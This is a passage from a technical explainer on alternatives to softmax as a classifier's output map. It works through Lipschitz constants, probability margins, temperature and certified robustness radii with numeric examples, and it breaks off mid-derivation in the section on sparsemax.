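# Alternatives to softmax and argmax as output maps for classifiers: effects on margins, smoothness and certified robustness

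## Logits, output maps, margins and certified radii

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks that compute a real number, called a logit, for each class. An output map turns the logits into probabilities, and the program reports the class with the highest probability. Softmax is the usual output map. Argmax picks the class with the largest logit, and it can also be treated as an output map that assigns that class probability 1.

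The choice of output map hardly matters for plain predictions, because nearly every map in use ranks the same class first. It does matter for robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change to an input below a stated size can alter its label. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change too small to see that flips the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes how, in the decade after adversarial examples were discovered, defences repeatedly worked against existing attacks and were then weakened by stronger or better-tuned ones. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation up to its size, including those nobody has tried.

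### From logits to probabilities

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox, and its logits are $z = (2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$. Logits can be any real numbers, but a vector of class probabilities lies in the probability simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1. With three classes, the simplex is a triangle with corners $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ and the uniform distribution at its centre. An output map is any function from logit vectors to the simplex.

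Hardmax is argmax written in this form. It sends the example to the corner $(1,0,0)$. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, describe its output as the point $p$ of the simplex that maximises $\sum_i p_i z_i$. If cat and dog tie for the highest logit, every point on the edge between their corners attains this maximum, so hardmax needs a tie-breaking rule.

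Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by the total. With a temperature $t > 0$, a number that divides the logits beforehand, the formula is

$$\text{softmax}_i(z/t) = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}.$$

At $t = 1$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87, so the probabilities come out at 0.574 for cat, 0.348 for dog and 0.078 for fox. The label is still cat. Other temperatures keep the label and change the probabilities a great deal:

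| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.361 | 0.343 | 0.296 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.456 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.987 |

The bottom row is nearly hardmax. To see that this happens in general, divide the top and bottom of the formula by $\exp(z_{\max}/t)$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit:

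$$\text{softmax}_i(z/t) = \frac{\exp(-(z_{\max}-z_i)/t)}{\sum_j \exp(-(z_{\max}-z_j)/t)}.$$

The winning class contributes $\exp(0) = 1$. Every other class contributes $e$ raised to a negative number divided by $t$, and this contribution goes to 0 as $t$ goes to 0. So the winner's share tends to 1 and the other shares tend to 0. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) notes that if $m$ classes tie for the lead, each of their shares tends to $1/m$. As $t$ grows, all the exponents approach 0 and the output approaches the centre of the simplex.

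The closer the largest logits are, the smaller $t$ must be for softmax to approximate hardmax. With only two classes, softmax gives the class with the larger logit a probability of $1/(1+\exp(-g/t))$, where $g$ is the difference between the logits. At $t = 0.1$, this probability is 0.99995 for a difference of 1 but only 0.525 for a difference of 0.01. At any temperature, softmax splits the probability almost evenly if the logits are close enough. Hardmax gives the larger logit a probability of 1 however small the difference, but its output jumps at a tie.

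### The properties by which maps differ

A map is continuous if a small enough change in the logits makes only a small change in the output. Being Lipschitz is a stricter condition, which puts a ceiling on the rate of change. The Lipschitz constant of a map $s$ is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input,

$$L = \sup_{z \neq z'} \frac{\|s(z)-s(z')\|}{\|z-z'\|},$$

with both distances Euclidean unless stated otherwise. A map is Lipschitz if this number is finite. Hardmax fails both tests. Move the logits from $(2,\ 1.999,\ 0)$ to $(1.999,\ 2,\ 0)$, a distance of about 0.0014, and the output leaps from one corner of the simplex to another, a distance of about 1.41. The ratio is 1,000 here, and it grows without limit as the two leading logits start closer together.

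*On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) lists properties that a map from scores to probabilities should have. The table below covers those that bear on robustness, along with exact zeros and plain continuity, for hardmax, softmax, sparsemax and sum normalisation. Sparsemax returns the point of the simplex nearest to the logit vector. Sum normalisation divides each score by the sum of the scores and makes sense only when they are positive.

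| Property | Hardmax | Softmax | Sparsemax | Division by the sum (positive scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reverses the order of two logits | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unchanged when the same constant is added to every logit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unchanged when the same positive number multiplies every logit | yes | no | no | yes |
| Can output exact zeros | yes | no | yes | no |
| Continuous | no | yes | yes | yes |
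| Lipschitz | no | yes | yes | no |

If an output map preserves the order of the logits, the runner-up class cannot get a higher probability than the top class, so the predicted label stays the same. Some maps can also rule out a class by giving it a probability of exactly 0, whereas softmax can only make the probability very small, because an exponential is never 0.

People disagree about the two invariances. Laha and colleagues give the example of $(0, 1)$ and $(100, 101)$. Sparsemax maps both pairs to $(0, 1)$, and softmax also gives both the same output. They argue that the second pair should map to nearly $(0.5, 0.5)$, as it would under a scale-invariant map, because a difference of 1 is small relative to values of 100. This objection is reasonable if the scores have a meaningful zero, as counts do. It is weaker for the logits of a network trained with softmax, because adding a constant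 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

Unless it gives the same output everywhere, a map that is invariant to rescaling cannot be Lipschitz, so it has no finite $L$ to use in a certificate. If the map gives different outputs for two logit vectors, multiplying both vectors by 0.001 leaves the outputs unchanged but brings the inputs a thousand times closer together. Repeating this makes the ratio in the definition of $L$ grow without bound. Laha and colleagues state this result, which applies to both hardmax and division by the sum.

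A Lipschitz output map cannot have both a small Lipschitz constant and a sharp output. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) measures sharpness by drawing a class at random from the output probabilities and averaging how far its logit falls below the largest logit. In the cat example, this average shortfall for softmax is 0.33 at temperature 1 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. The paper shows that a map guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most $\delta$ on every input must have a Lipschitz constant at least of the order of $1/\delta$.

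A two-class example shows why. With logits $(4\delta, 0)$, the map must give the first class a probability of at least 3/4 to keep the shortfall within $\delta$. With the logits swapped, it must give the second class at least 3/4. The two inputs lie $4\sqrt{2}\,\delta$ apart and the outputs at least $\sqrt{2}/2$ apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at least $1/(8\delta)$. Better design can improve the constant factor, and for some ways of measuring distance it can remove a dependence on the number of classes, but the Lipschitz constant must still grow at least in proportion to $1/\delta$.

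### The basic certificate

The logit gap and the probability margin both measure the winning class's lead. The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest, here $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The probability margin is the same difference taken after the output map. It is 0.226 for softmax at temperature 1, and exactly 1 for hardmax whenever there is no tie. Dividing either lead by a bound on how fast it can shrink as the input changes gives a certified radius.

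The standard version comes from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018). Let $F$ be the function from inputs to scores, with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, and let the top two scores at an input $x$ differ by $M$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ (from here on a vector) to the input changes the scores by a vector $\Delta$, and by the Lipschitz bound, $\|\Delta\| \le L\|\delta\|$.

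Consider the winner $a$ and any rival $b$. The lead of $a$ over $b$ was at least $M$, and it changes by $\Delta_a - \Delta_b$. The worst case for $a$ is that its own score falls while the rival's rises, so the loss is at most $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$. These two changes share one budget, since $\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|^2$, and under such a budget the sum is largest when the two are equal. Each is then $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt{2}$, and together they make $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. The new lead is therefore at least

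$$M - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|,$$

which stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius. It covers every rival because the argument held for an arbitrary one. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to Euclidean distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the factor becomes $2^{1-1/p}$ when a $p$-norm measures both the inputs and the scores. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel value ($p = \infty$), the factor is 2.

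In the cat example, suppose the network has Lipschitz constant 1 from pixels to logits. The logit gap is 0.5, so the certified radius is $0.5/1.414 = 0.354$. If the photograph is a 32 by 32 colour image, it has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker could shift every value by about 0.0064, or 1.6 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or move a single value by 90 steps, and the label would stay "cat". With a Lipschitz constant of 20 and the same logits, the radius is only 0.018.

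Multiplying the network's last layer by 10 changes the logits to $(20,\ 15,\ 0)$ and raises the softmax probability of cat from 57% to 99.3%. The gap grows tenfold, but so does the Lipschitz constant, so the radius stays at 0.354. Confidence on its own is therefore no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show the same thing on an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a logit gap of 10.2 on this image, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be above 100. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

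How useful a certificate is in practice depends mostly on how accurately the Lipschitz constant $L$ is known. Computing $L$ exactly is infeasible for a large network, so people use an upper bound, and a loose bound makes the certified radius needlessly small. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the perturbations an attack needed had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times larger. Most of the gap came from overestimating $L$ by a factor of about 40.

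They then trained the network with $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ added to every logit except the correct one, so that the correct logit had to exceed the others by the margin needed to certify a radius of $c$. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, and attacks found perturbations only 1.72 times as large as the certified radius. The retrained network's certified radius was larger than the perturbation that had been enough to fool the ordinary network. On a larger network trained to read house numbers, the method reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.3% to 96.4%.

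A certificate shows that a label is stable but not that it is correct, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some stated size.

There are two main ways to get a certificate of this kind. One is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, typically by multiplying the constants of its layers or by building each layer so that its constant is at most 1. The other, randomized smoothing, classifies by averaging the network's output over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. The averaging limits how fast the result can change, for any network. The Lipschitz guarantee is deterministic and takes one run of the network. Smoothing needs thousands of runs and its guarantee holds only with high probability, but it works for networks whose Lipschitz constant can't be usefully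 bound. Brau and colleagues show that the usual smoothing radius is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, once the averaged probabilities are suitably rescaled, so both methods need a margin and a bound on smoothness.

The output map affects both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Halving the temperature of softmax roughly doubles the probability margin in the cat example, from 0.226 to 0.456, and exactly doubles the Lipschitz constant, which is 1/2 at temperature 1 according to *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025). *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) places sparsemax between hardmax, which has the largest possible margins but no Lipschitz constant, and softmax, which is smooth but shrinks the margins.

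Researchers disagree about which output map to use, and there are five options to consider. The most conservative is to keep softmax and tune its temperature. Another is to project the logits onto the simplex, as sparsemax does, which gives wider margins and exact zeros while keeping the map Lipschitz. A third is to normalise with powers or other functions instead of exponentials. A fourth is to drop the map and certify on the logits. Tsuzuku and colleagues lean towards this option, noting that in a network ending in softmax, only the part before the softmax needs to enter the calculation. The fifth comes from randomized smoothing, which needs a bounded output to average over noisy copies of the input. That output can be either a hard vote for each copy or a soft score that keeps some of the network's uncertainty.

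## Keeping softmax and setting its temperature

Besides being convenient, softmax combines several useful mathematical properties, and its maximum rate of change is known exactly. Its weakness is that the margin becomes small when there are many classes.

### Why softmax is the default

Softmax maximises the same average logit as hardmax, $\sum_i p_i z_i$, but with a bonus for spreading the probability out:

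$$\max_p\ \sum_i p_i z_i + t\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 at a corner of the simplex and largest at the centre. The entries of $p$ must sum to 1, so raising one class's probability means lowering another's. At the maximum, no small shift of this kind improves the objective, so the derivative $z_i - t(\log p_i + 1)$ is the same for every class. This makes $p_i$ proportional to $\exp(z_i/t)$, which is softmax. With the cat, dog and fox logits $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$ and $t = 1$, the objective is 2 for hardmax, 2.265 for the uniform distribution and 2.555 for softmax.

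The best achievable score is $t\log\sum_i \exp(z_i/t)$, a smooth approximation of the maximum called log-sum-exp. Its gradient is again softmax. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) uses both descriptions of softmax and derives the Lipschitz bound from the gradient description, because the rate at which a gradient changes is the curvature of the original function.

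Softmax also always gives a higher logit a higher probability, because the ratio of the probabilities of classes $i$ and $j$ is $\exp((z_i - z_j)/t)$. Anyone who knows $t$ can therefore recover every difference between logits from the output. Sparsemax loses this information for the classes it sets to zero.

Softmax also suits the log loss, which networks are usually trained to minimise. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. If 70% of photographs of some kind show cats and the rest show dogs, a forecaster who gives cats probability $q$ has expected loss $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. A map that can output exact zeros risks an infinite log loss, which softmax avoids because its probabilities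 are always positive.

The log loss is proper whichever map produces the probabilities, so any other map with strictly positive outputs could use it too. With softmax, the log loss is also convex in the logits and has a simple gradient, $(p - e_y)/t$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the photograph does show a cat, the gradient at $t = 1$ is $(-0.426,\ 0.348,\ 0.078)$, so a training step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. *Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) proves that the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt{2}(1-p_y)/t$ for any number of classes.

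### How fast the probabilities can change

The logarithm of a softmax output is $\log p_i = z_i/t - \log\sum_k \exp(z_k/t)$. Its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $(1 - p_j)/t$ if $i = j$ and $-p_j/t$ otherwise. Multiplying by $p_i$ gives the derivative of $p_i$ itself, and collecting these derivatives in a matrix gives the Jacobian

$$J = \frac{1}{t}\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right).$$

For the cat photograph at $t = 1$ this is

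$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.245 & -0.200 & -0.045 \\ -0.200 & 0.227 & -0.027 \\ -0.045 & -0.027 & 0.072 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the cat logit by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.0024 to the probability of cat, taking 0.0020 from dog and 0.0004 from fox. Each row sums to zero (up to rounding) because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) notes that the Jacobian is zero only in this direction.

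The Lipschitz constant is the most that $J$ can stretch a vector, at any output $p$. $J$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its greatest stretch is its largest eigenvalue, which is the maximum of $v^\top J v$ over vectors $v$ of length 1. Writing this out gives

$$v^\top J v = \frac{1}{t}\left[\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\right].$$

The bracket is the variance of a random variable that takes the value $v_i$ with probability $p_i$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the smallest and largest entries of $v$. The variance is at most the average squared distance from the midpoint of $a$ and $b$, and every value lies within $(b-a)/2$ of that midpoint, so the variance is at most $(b-a)^2/4$. Since $v$ has length 1, $(b-a)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2) \le 2$, so the variance is at most 1/2.

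The largest eigenvalue is therefore at most $1/(2t)$. Adding up the small changes along a straight line between two logit vectors extends the bound to any distance, so $1/(2t)$ is a Lipschitz constant for softmax. *ControlJEPA* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) both prove the bound using this variance. For the cat photograph, the largest eigenvalue is 0.436, close to the bound.

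Reaching the limit of 1/2 exactly requires two classes to have probability 1/2 each and the rest to have zero. A tie does this when there are only two classes. With three or more, softmax gives every class a positive probability, so it can only approach the limit.

In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Pravin Nair proved that the same bound holds in every $p$-norm. For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, the stretch at $t = 1$ is the largest value of $2p_i(1-p_i)$ over the classes, which equals 1/2 when any class has probability 1/2. With $c$ classes, the logits $(\log(c-1),\ 0, \dots, 0)$ achieve this. An interpolation inequality extends the bound to every norm in between, where softmax with three or more classes again approaches 1/2 without reaching it. For ten logits, two at 0 and eight at −20, Nair computed a ratio of 0.49999995.

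Before this, much of the literature used a constant of 1. Nair lists nine papers that used it, including the one by Laha and colleagues, and says that authors often credited the figure to Gao and Pavel. Luo and colleagues made the same correction in their survey. A constant of 1 is safe, but it halves every certified radius that depends on it. Too small a constant is worse because it overstates the radius. One paper from 2022 gave 1/4, and a certificate based on that would give twice the radius that the true constant supports.

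Nair also added small random changes to a ResNet-50 classifier's logits for 25,000 images and recorded the largest ratio of output change to logit change. The ratio stayed well below 1/2 on both CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). This is weak evidence that a constant smaller than 1/2 would suffice in practice, because an attacker doesn't choose directions at random. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 3% of its length along the direction that raises the top class's logit and lowers the runner-up's equally. The Euclidean ratio would therefore be low even if the top two classes were exactly tied.

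Language models also use softmax to weight the words they attend to. The same test on their attention scores gave 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so real scores come close to the worst case. In a simple control task with two actions and a temperature of 0.25, the measured ratio was 1.9996, close to the 2 given by the formula $1/(2t)$.

### What the margin costs

Lowering the temperature $t$ always widens the margin between the top two probabilities. If $g$ is the gap between the top two logits, the runner-up's probability is $\exp(-g/t)$ times the top probability $p_{\max}$, so the margin is $p_{\max}(1 - \exp(-g/t))$. Both factors grow as $t$ falls. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) proves this for $p_{\max}$ in a lemma, and the second factor grows because $\exp(-g/t)$ shrinks.

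How much margin there is depends on the number of classes. Take logits $(d, 0, \dots, 0)$ over $c$ classes, so that the winner leads all its rivals by the same amount. The winner's probability is $e^{d/t}/(e^{d/t}+c-1)$ and each rival's is $1/(e^{d/t}+c-1)$. Subtracting gives the margin

$$\frac{e^{d/t}-1}{e^{d/t}+c-1}.$$

The table below uses $d = 1$. The certified radius is the margin divided by the product of $\sqrt{2}$ and the Lipschitz constant. The last two columns give this radius for a network whose own Lipschitz constant from pixels to logits is 1.

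| Temperature | Lipschitz constant of softmax | Margin, 10 classes | Margin, 1,000 classes | Radius, 10 classes | Radius, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.0006 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.002 | 0.207 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.006 | 0.276 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.843 | 0.051 | 0.298 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.9995 | 0.957 | 0.141 | 0.135 |
| 0.05 | 10 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

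At temperature 1 with 1,000 classes, the 999 rival classes together hold 99.7% of the probability, because softmax gives each of them a small but nonzero share. Lowering the temperature $t$ increases the margin, but it also raises the Lipschitz constant. At first the margin grows faster, so the certified radius increases. Once the margin is close to 1, it can barely grow, while the Lipschitz constant still doubles each time $t$ is halved, so the radius shrinks.

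The largest certified radius is about 0.310 for 10 classes, at $t \approx 0.31$, and about 0.140 for 1,000 classes, at $t \approx 0.11$. Certifying from the logits alone would give $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$ in both cases. The best temperature is proportional to the logit gap $d$, so a temperature that suits an image with a wide gap is too high for one with a narrow gap.

The effect of $c$ is smaller than it looks from the row for $t = 1$. Setting the margin to 1/2 gives $e^{d/t} = c + 1$, so the required temperature is $d/\log(c+1)$, which is 0.417 for 10 classes and 0.145 for 1,000. With a hundred times as many classes, the temperature must be about 2.9 times lower, which makes the Lipschitz constant about 2.9 times higher. The main argument for sparsemax is that it avoids this logarithmic factor.

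Equal rivals are also the worst case for softmax. If only one rival is close and the other logits are far below, the margin is nearly the two-class value, which for $d = 1$ and $t = 1$ is 0.462 however many classes there are. Real images fall between these two cases. For example, if a 1,000-class network gives high logits only to husky and one other breed, the margin is close to the two-class value.

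People who use the probabilities commonly fit $t$ on held-out images after training, so that, for example, predictions given 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. This value of $t$ need not give the largest certified radius. A temperature used only during training, as in some margin losses and in defensive distillation, differs because it changes the logits the network learns.

### How far a reported confidence can move

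Certifying a label depends on the margin, and softmax seems unnecessary for that. The case for softmax is stronger when the guarantee concerns the probability. A doctor may act differently on "melanoma, 95%" than on "melanoma, 51%", but a certificate for the label does not distinguish between the two.

If a network has Lipschitz constant $K$ from pixels to logits, changing the image by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the probability vector by at most $K\varepsilon/(2t)$. The probability $p_a$ of a single class has a tighter bound. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $p_a(e_a - p)/t$, and the inequality from *Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity* limits the gradient's length to $\sqrt{2}\,p_a(1-p_a)/t$. This is at most $\sqrt{2}/(4t)$, or $0.354/t$. With $K = 1$, $t = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the probability of a class can move by at most 0.088, so the 57.4%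 for cat stays between 48.6% and 66.2%.

At $t = 0.1$ the same calculation allows a movement of 0.88. The reported 99.3% could then fall to about 11%, which is hardly a guarantee. But the bound assumes that the slope is always at its steepest, and softmax is nearly flat when it is confident. The factor $p_a(1-p_a)$ captures this flatness, and dividing by it gives a better result. The log-odds of a class, $\log(p_a/(1-p_a))$, can change by at most

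$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,K\varepsilon}{t}.$$

At $t = 0.1$ the log-odds of cat are 5.0 and can fall by at most 3.54, to 1.46, which is a probability of 81%. A single Lipschitz constant for the probabilities would lose nearly all of this guarantee. Halving $t$ doubles the amount by which the log-odds can move, and roughly doubles the log-odds themselves when only one other class is close.

Some guarantees bound the change in each logit separately. If no logit changes by more than $\eta$, a lemma in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* bounds the sum of the absolute changes in the softmax probabilities by $\eta/t$, where $t$ is the temperature. Because the probabilities always sum to one, no single probability changes by more than $\eta/(2t)$.

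*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses bounds of this kind in conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common method includes every label whose softmax probability exceeds a threshold computed from held-out data. For this guarantee to hold under attack, the set must also include every label whose softmax probability an attacker could push over the threshold, so a tighter bound on how far those probabilities can move gives a smaller, more useful set.

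In their networks each logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best case for a label is that its own logit rises by $\varepsilon$ while all the others fall by $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a target of 90%, the softmax sets held 2.38 labels on average, while sets based on a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$ applied to each logit separately, held 1.72. Without an attacker, on an ordinary ResNet-50, softmax was slightly better, with 1.09 labels against 1.14 for the sigmoid.

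The reversal is likely because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Raising one logit by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the rest by $\varepsilon$ has the same effect on softmax as raising that one by $2\varepsilon$, whereas the sigmoid's input changes by only $\varepsilon$. Part of softmax's disadvantage comes from the form of the network's Lipschitz guarantee. If the whole logit vector had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the factor of 2 in the log-odds bound would become $\sqrt{2}$. The sigmoid scores also needn't sum to 1, so they can't replace softmax in applications that require a probability distribution over the classes.

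### Softmax inside a verifier

Verification programs can find lower and upper limits for each logit without a Lipschitz constant, by tracing a set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer. Setting one class's logit to its lower limit and all the others to their upper limits then gives the simplest lower bound on that class's probability. This is the tightest bound that follows from the limits alone, but there may be no single input that produces all those values at once.

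*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds that vary with the logits, so that a solver can search for the worst input while taking the rest of the network into account. The upper bound must be concave and the lower bound convex so that the solver can find the optimum reliably. For the upper bound, $p_1$ can be written as $e^r$, where $r = z_1 - \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$. Log-sum-exp is convex, so $r$ is concave. Over the possible range of $r$, $e^r$ lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, and putting $r$ into that line gives a concave upper bound. For the lower bound, the paper replaces each exponential in the denominator of softmax with a straight line above it.

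They used these bounds to calculate how bad the probabilities of an ensemble of five networks could become. On handwritten digits, the average log loss was 0.105. The new bounds guaranteed a loss of at most 0.251 when every pixel could change by 2 steps out of 256, and at most 0.690 at 4 steps. The geometric mean probability of the correct digit was therefore 90%, and could fall no lower than 78% and 50%, respectively. Older bounds made only of straight lines gave losses of 0.265 and 0.726. The new guarantees are about 5% lower, but the solver took 92 seconds per image instead of 11, so the older bounds may well be good enough for an output layer.

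The gain was much larger for softmax inside a network, as in transformers, where it computes the attention weights. There, even certifying the label requires bounding softmax. For one transformer that classifies digits, Wei and colleagues raised the share of images certified against changes of 6 steps from 11% to 46%, using linear approximations of their curved bounds.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed how to find the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each logit has its own upper and lower limits. If all logits but one are fixed, the sum only rises or only falls as the last one increases, so the minimum has every logit at one of its limits. With $c$ logits there are $2^c$ such combinations, but they proved that, after sorting the classes by weight, it's enough to check $c + 1$ of them. In these, the logits of the classes with the smallest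 weights are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits.

The margin between cat and dog is a weighted sum with weights 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 for fox. If each logit can move by 0.2, there are four combinations to check: all logits low (margin 0.226), only dog high (0.047), dog and fox high (0.045), and all high (0.226). The worst-case margin is 0.045, so the label is safe.

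In small transformers that tell the digit 0 from 1, the exact method raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% when each pixel could change by up to 3% of its range. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can do better using only separate limits on each logit, so further progress has to come from information about how the logits change together.

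Confidence can also be part of the property a verifier proves. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, looked for guarantees that cover every input. No useful classifier can keep its label under small changes to every input, since some inputs lie at the boundary between classes. They therefore required stability only where the confidence exceeds a threshold. To handle softmax, they bounded the top probability between the sigmoid of $g - \log(c-1)$ and the sigmoid of $g$, where $g$ is the logit gap and $c$ is the number of classes. The bounds coincide for two classes but can be 0.5 apart for ten and 0.94 apart for 1,000, so the logit gap is a poor guide to confidence when there are many classes.

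On a two-class network for credit decisions, with at most 50 neurons, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. The 0.75 threshold depends on the temperature. A probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, and halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1. The same guarantee for the same network would then start at a confidence of 0.9.

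## Projecting the logits onto the simplex: sparsemax and entmax

Softmax gives every class some probability, however low its logit, so its margin shrinks as the number of classes grows. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, gives low-scoring classes a probability of exactly zero. Instead of exponentiating the logits, it subtracts the same amount from each and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining values sum to 1.

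Martins and Astudillo wanted sparsemax to produce short lists of plausible labels, rather than to improve robustness. They argued that it keeps most of softmax's convenient properties, since it is easy to differentiate and has a convex training loss. Sparsemax is attractive for robustness certificates because no other map that treats all classes alike and has the same Lipschitz constant gives a larger probability margin.

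### How sparsemax works

As noted earlier, sparsemax returns the point of the simplex nearest to the logit vector:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the simplex. To see why subtraction solves this problem, take two classes that both have positive probability at the nearest point. Moving a little probability from one to the other, in either direction, must not bring $p$ closer to $z$. This requires $p_i - z_i$ to be the same for both classes, so every class with positive probability satisfies $p_i = z_i - \tau$ for one shared threshold $\tau$. Similarly, a class can only have zero probability if its logit is at most $\tau$. Together these give

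$$\text{sparsemax}_i(z) = \max(0,\ z_i - \tau).$$

It remains to find $\tau$. If exactly the top $k$ classes have positive probability, their logits minus $\tau$ must sum to 1, so $\tau$ equals the sum of the top $k$ logits, minus 1, divided by $k$. The algorithm sorts the logits and takes the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th logit still exceeds this threshold. Suppose the photograph from the earlier examples could also show a wolf, and the logits are 2 for cat, 1.5 for dog, 1.4 for wolf and 0 for fox:

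| $k$ | Class that joins | Its logit | Sum of top $k$ logits | Threshold | Logit above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | dog | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | yes |
| 3 | wolf | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 | yes |
| 4 | fox | 0 | 4.9 | 0.975 | no |

The threshold is therefore 1.3, and the probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for wolf and 0 for fox. Sorting $c$ logits takes on the order of $c \log c$ steps, but other algorithms can find the threshold in on the order of $c$ steps. Martins and Astudillo mention the sort as a possible drawback, because graphics processors handle it less well than softmax's exponentials.

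The derivative is simple. If the cat logit rises by 0.01, the threshold rises by a third of that, because three classes share the probability. Cat gains 0.0067, dog and wolf lose 0.0033 each, and fox stays at zero. In general the Jacobian is

$$J = \text{diag}(s) - \frac{1}{k}ss^\top,$$

where $s$ has a 1 for each of the $k$ classes with positive probability and 0 elsewhere. It depends on which classes have positive probability, but not on how large those probabilities are.

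Sparsemax has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because projecting onto a convex set never increases distances. Let $p$ and $q$ be the projections of $z$ and $z'$. Since the simplex is convex, the straight line from $p$ to $q$ stays inside it. Moving from $p$ towards $q$ can't bring the point closer to $z$, so the angle between $z - p$ and $q - p$ is at least 90 degrees, and $(z-p)\cdot(q-p) \le 0$. The same reasoning at $q$ gives $(z'-q)\cdot(p-q) \le 0$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

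$$\|q-p\|^2 \le (q-p)\cdot(z'-z) \le \|q-p\|\,\|z'-z\|,$$

and dividing by $\|q-p\|$ gives $\|q-p\| \le \|z'-z\|$. No smaller constant works. If two classes both have positive probability, raising one logit by a small amount and lowering the other by the same amount changes their probabilities by exactly those amounts.

### The margin at equal smoothness

Let $g$ be the logit gap. If the top two classes both have positive probability, the threshold cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the probability margin is exactly $g$. The runner-up gets zero when its logit $z_2$ is at most $(z_1 + z_2 - 1)/2$, which rearranges to $g \ge 1$. The winner then has all the probability. So for any number of classes,

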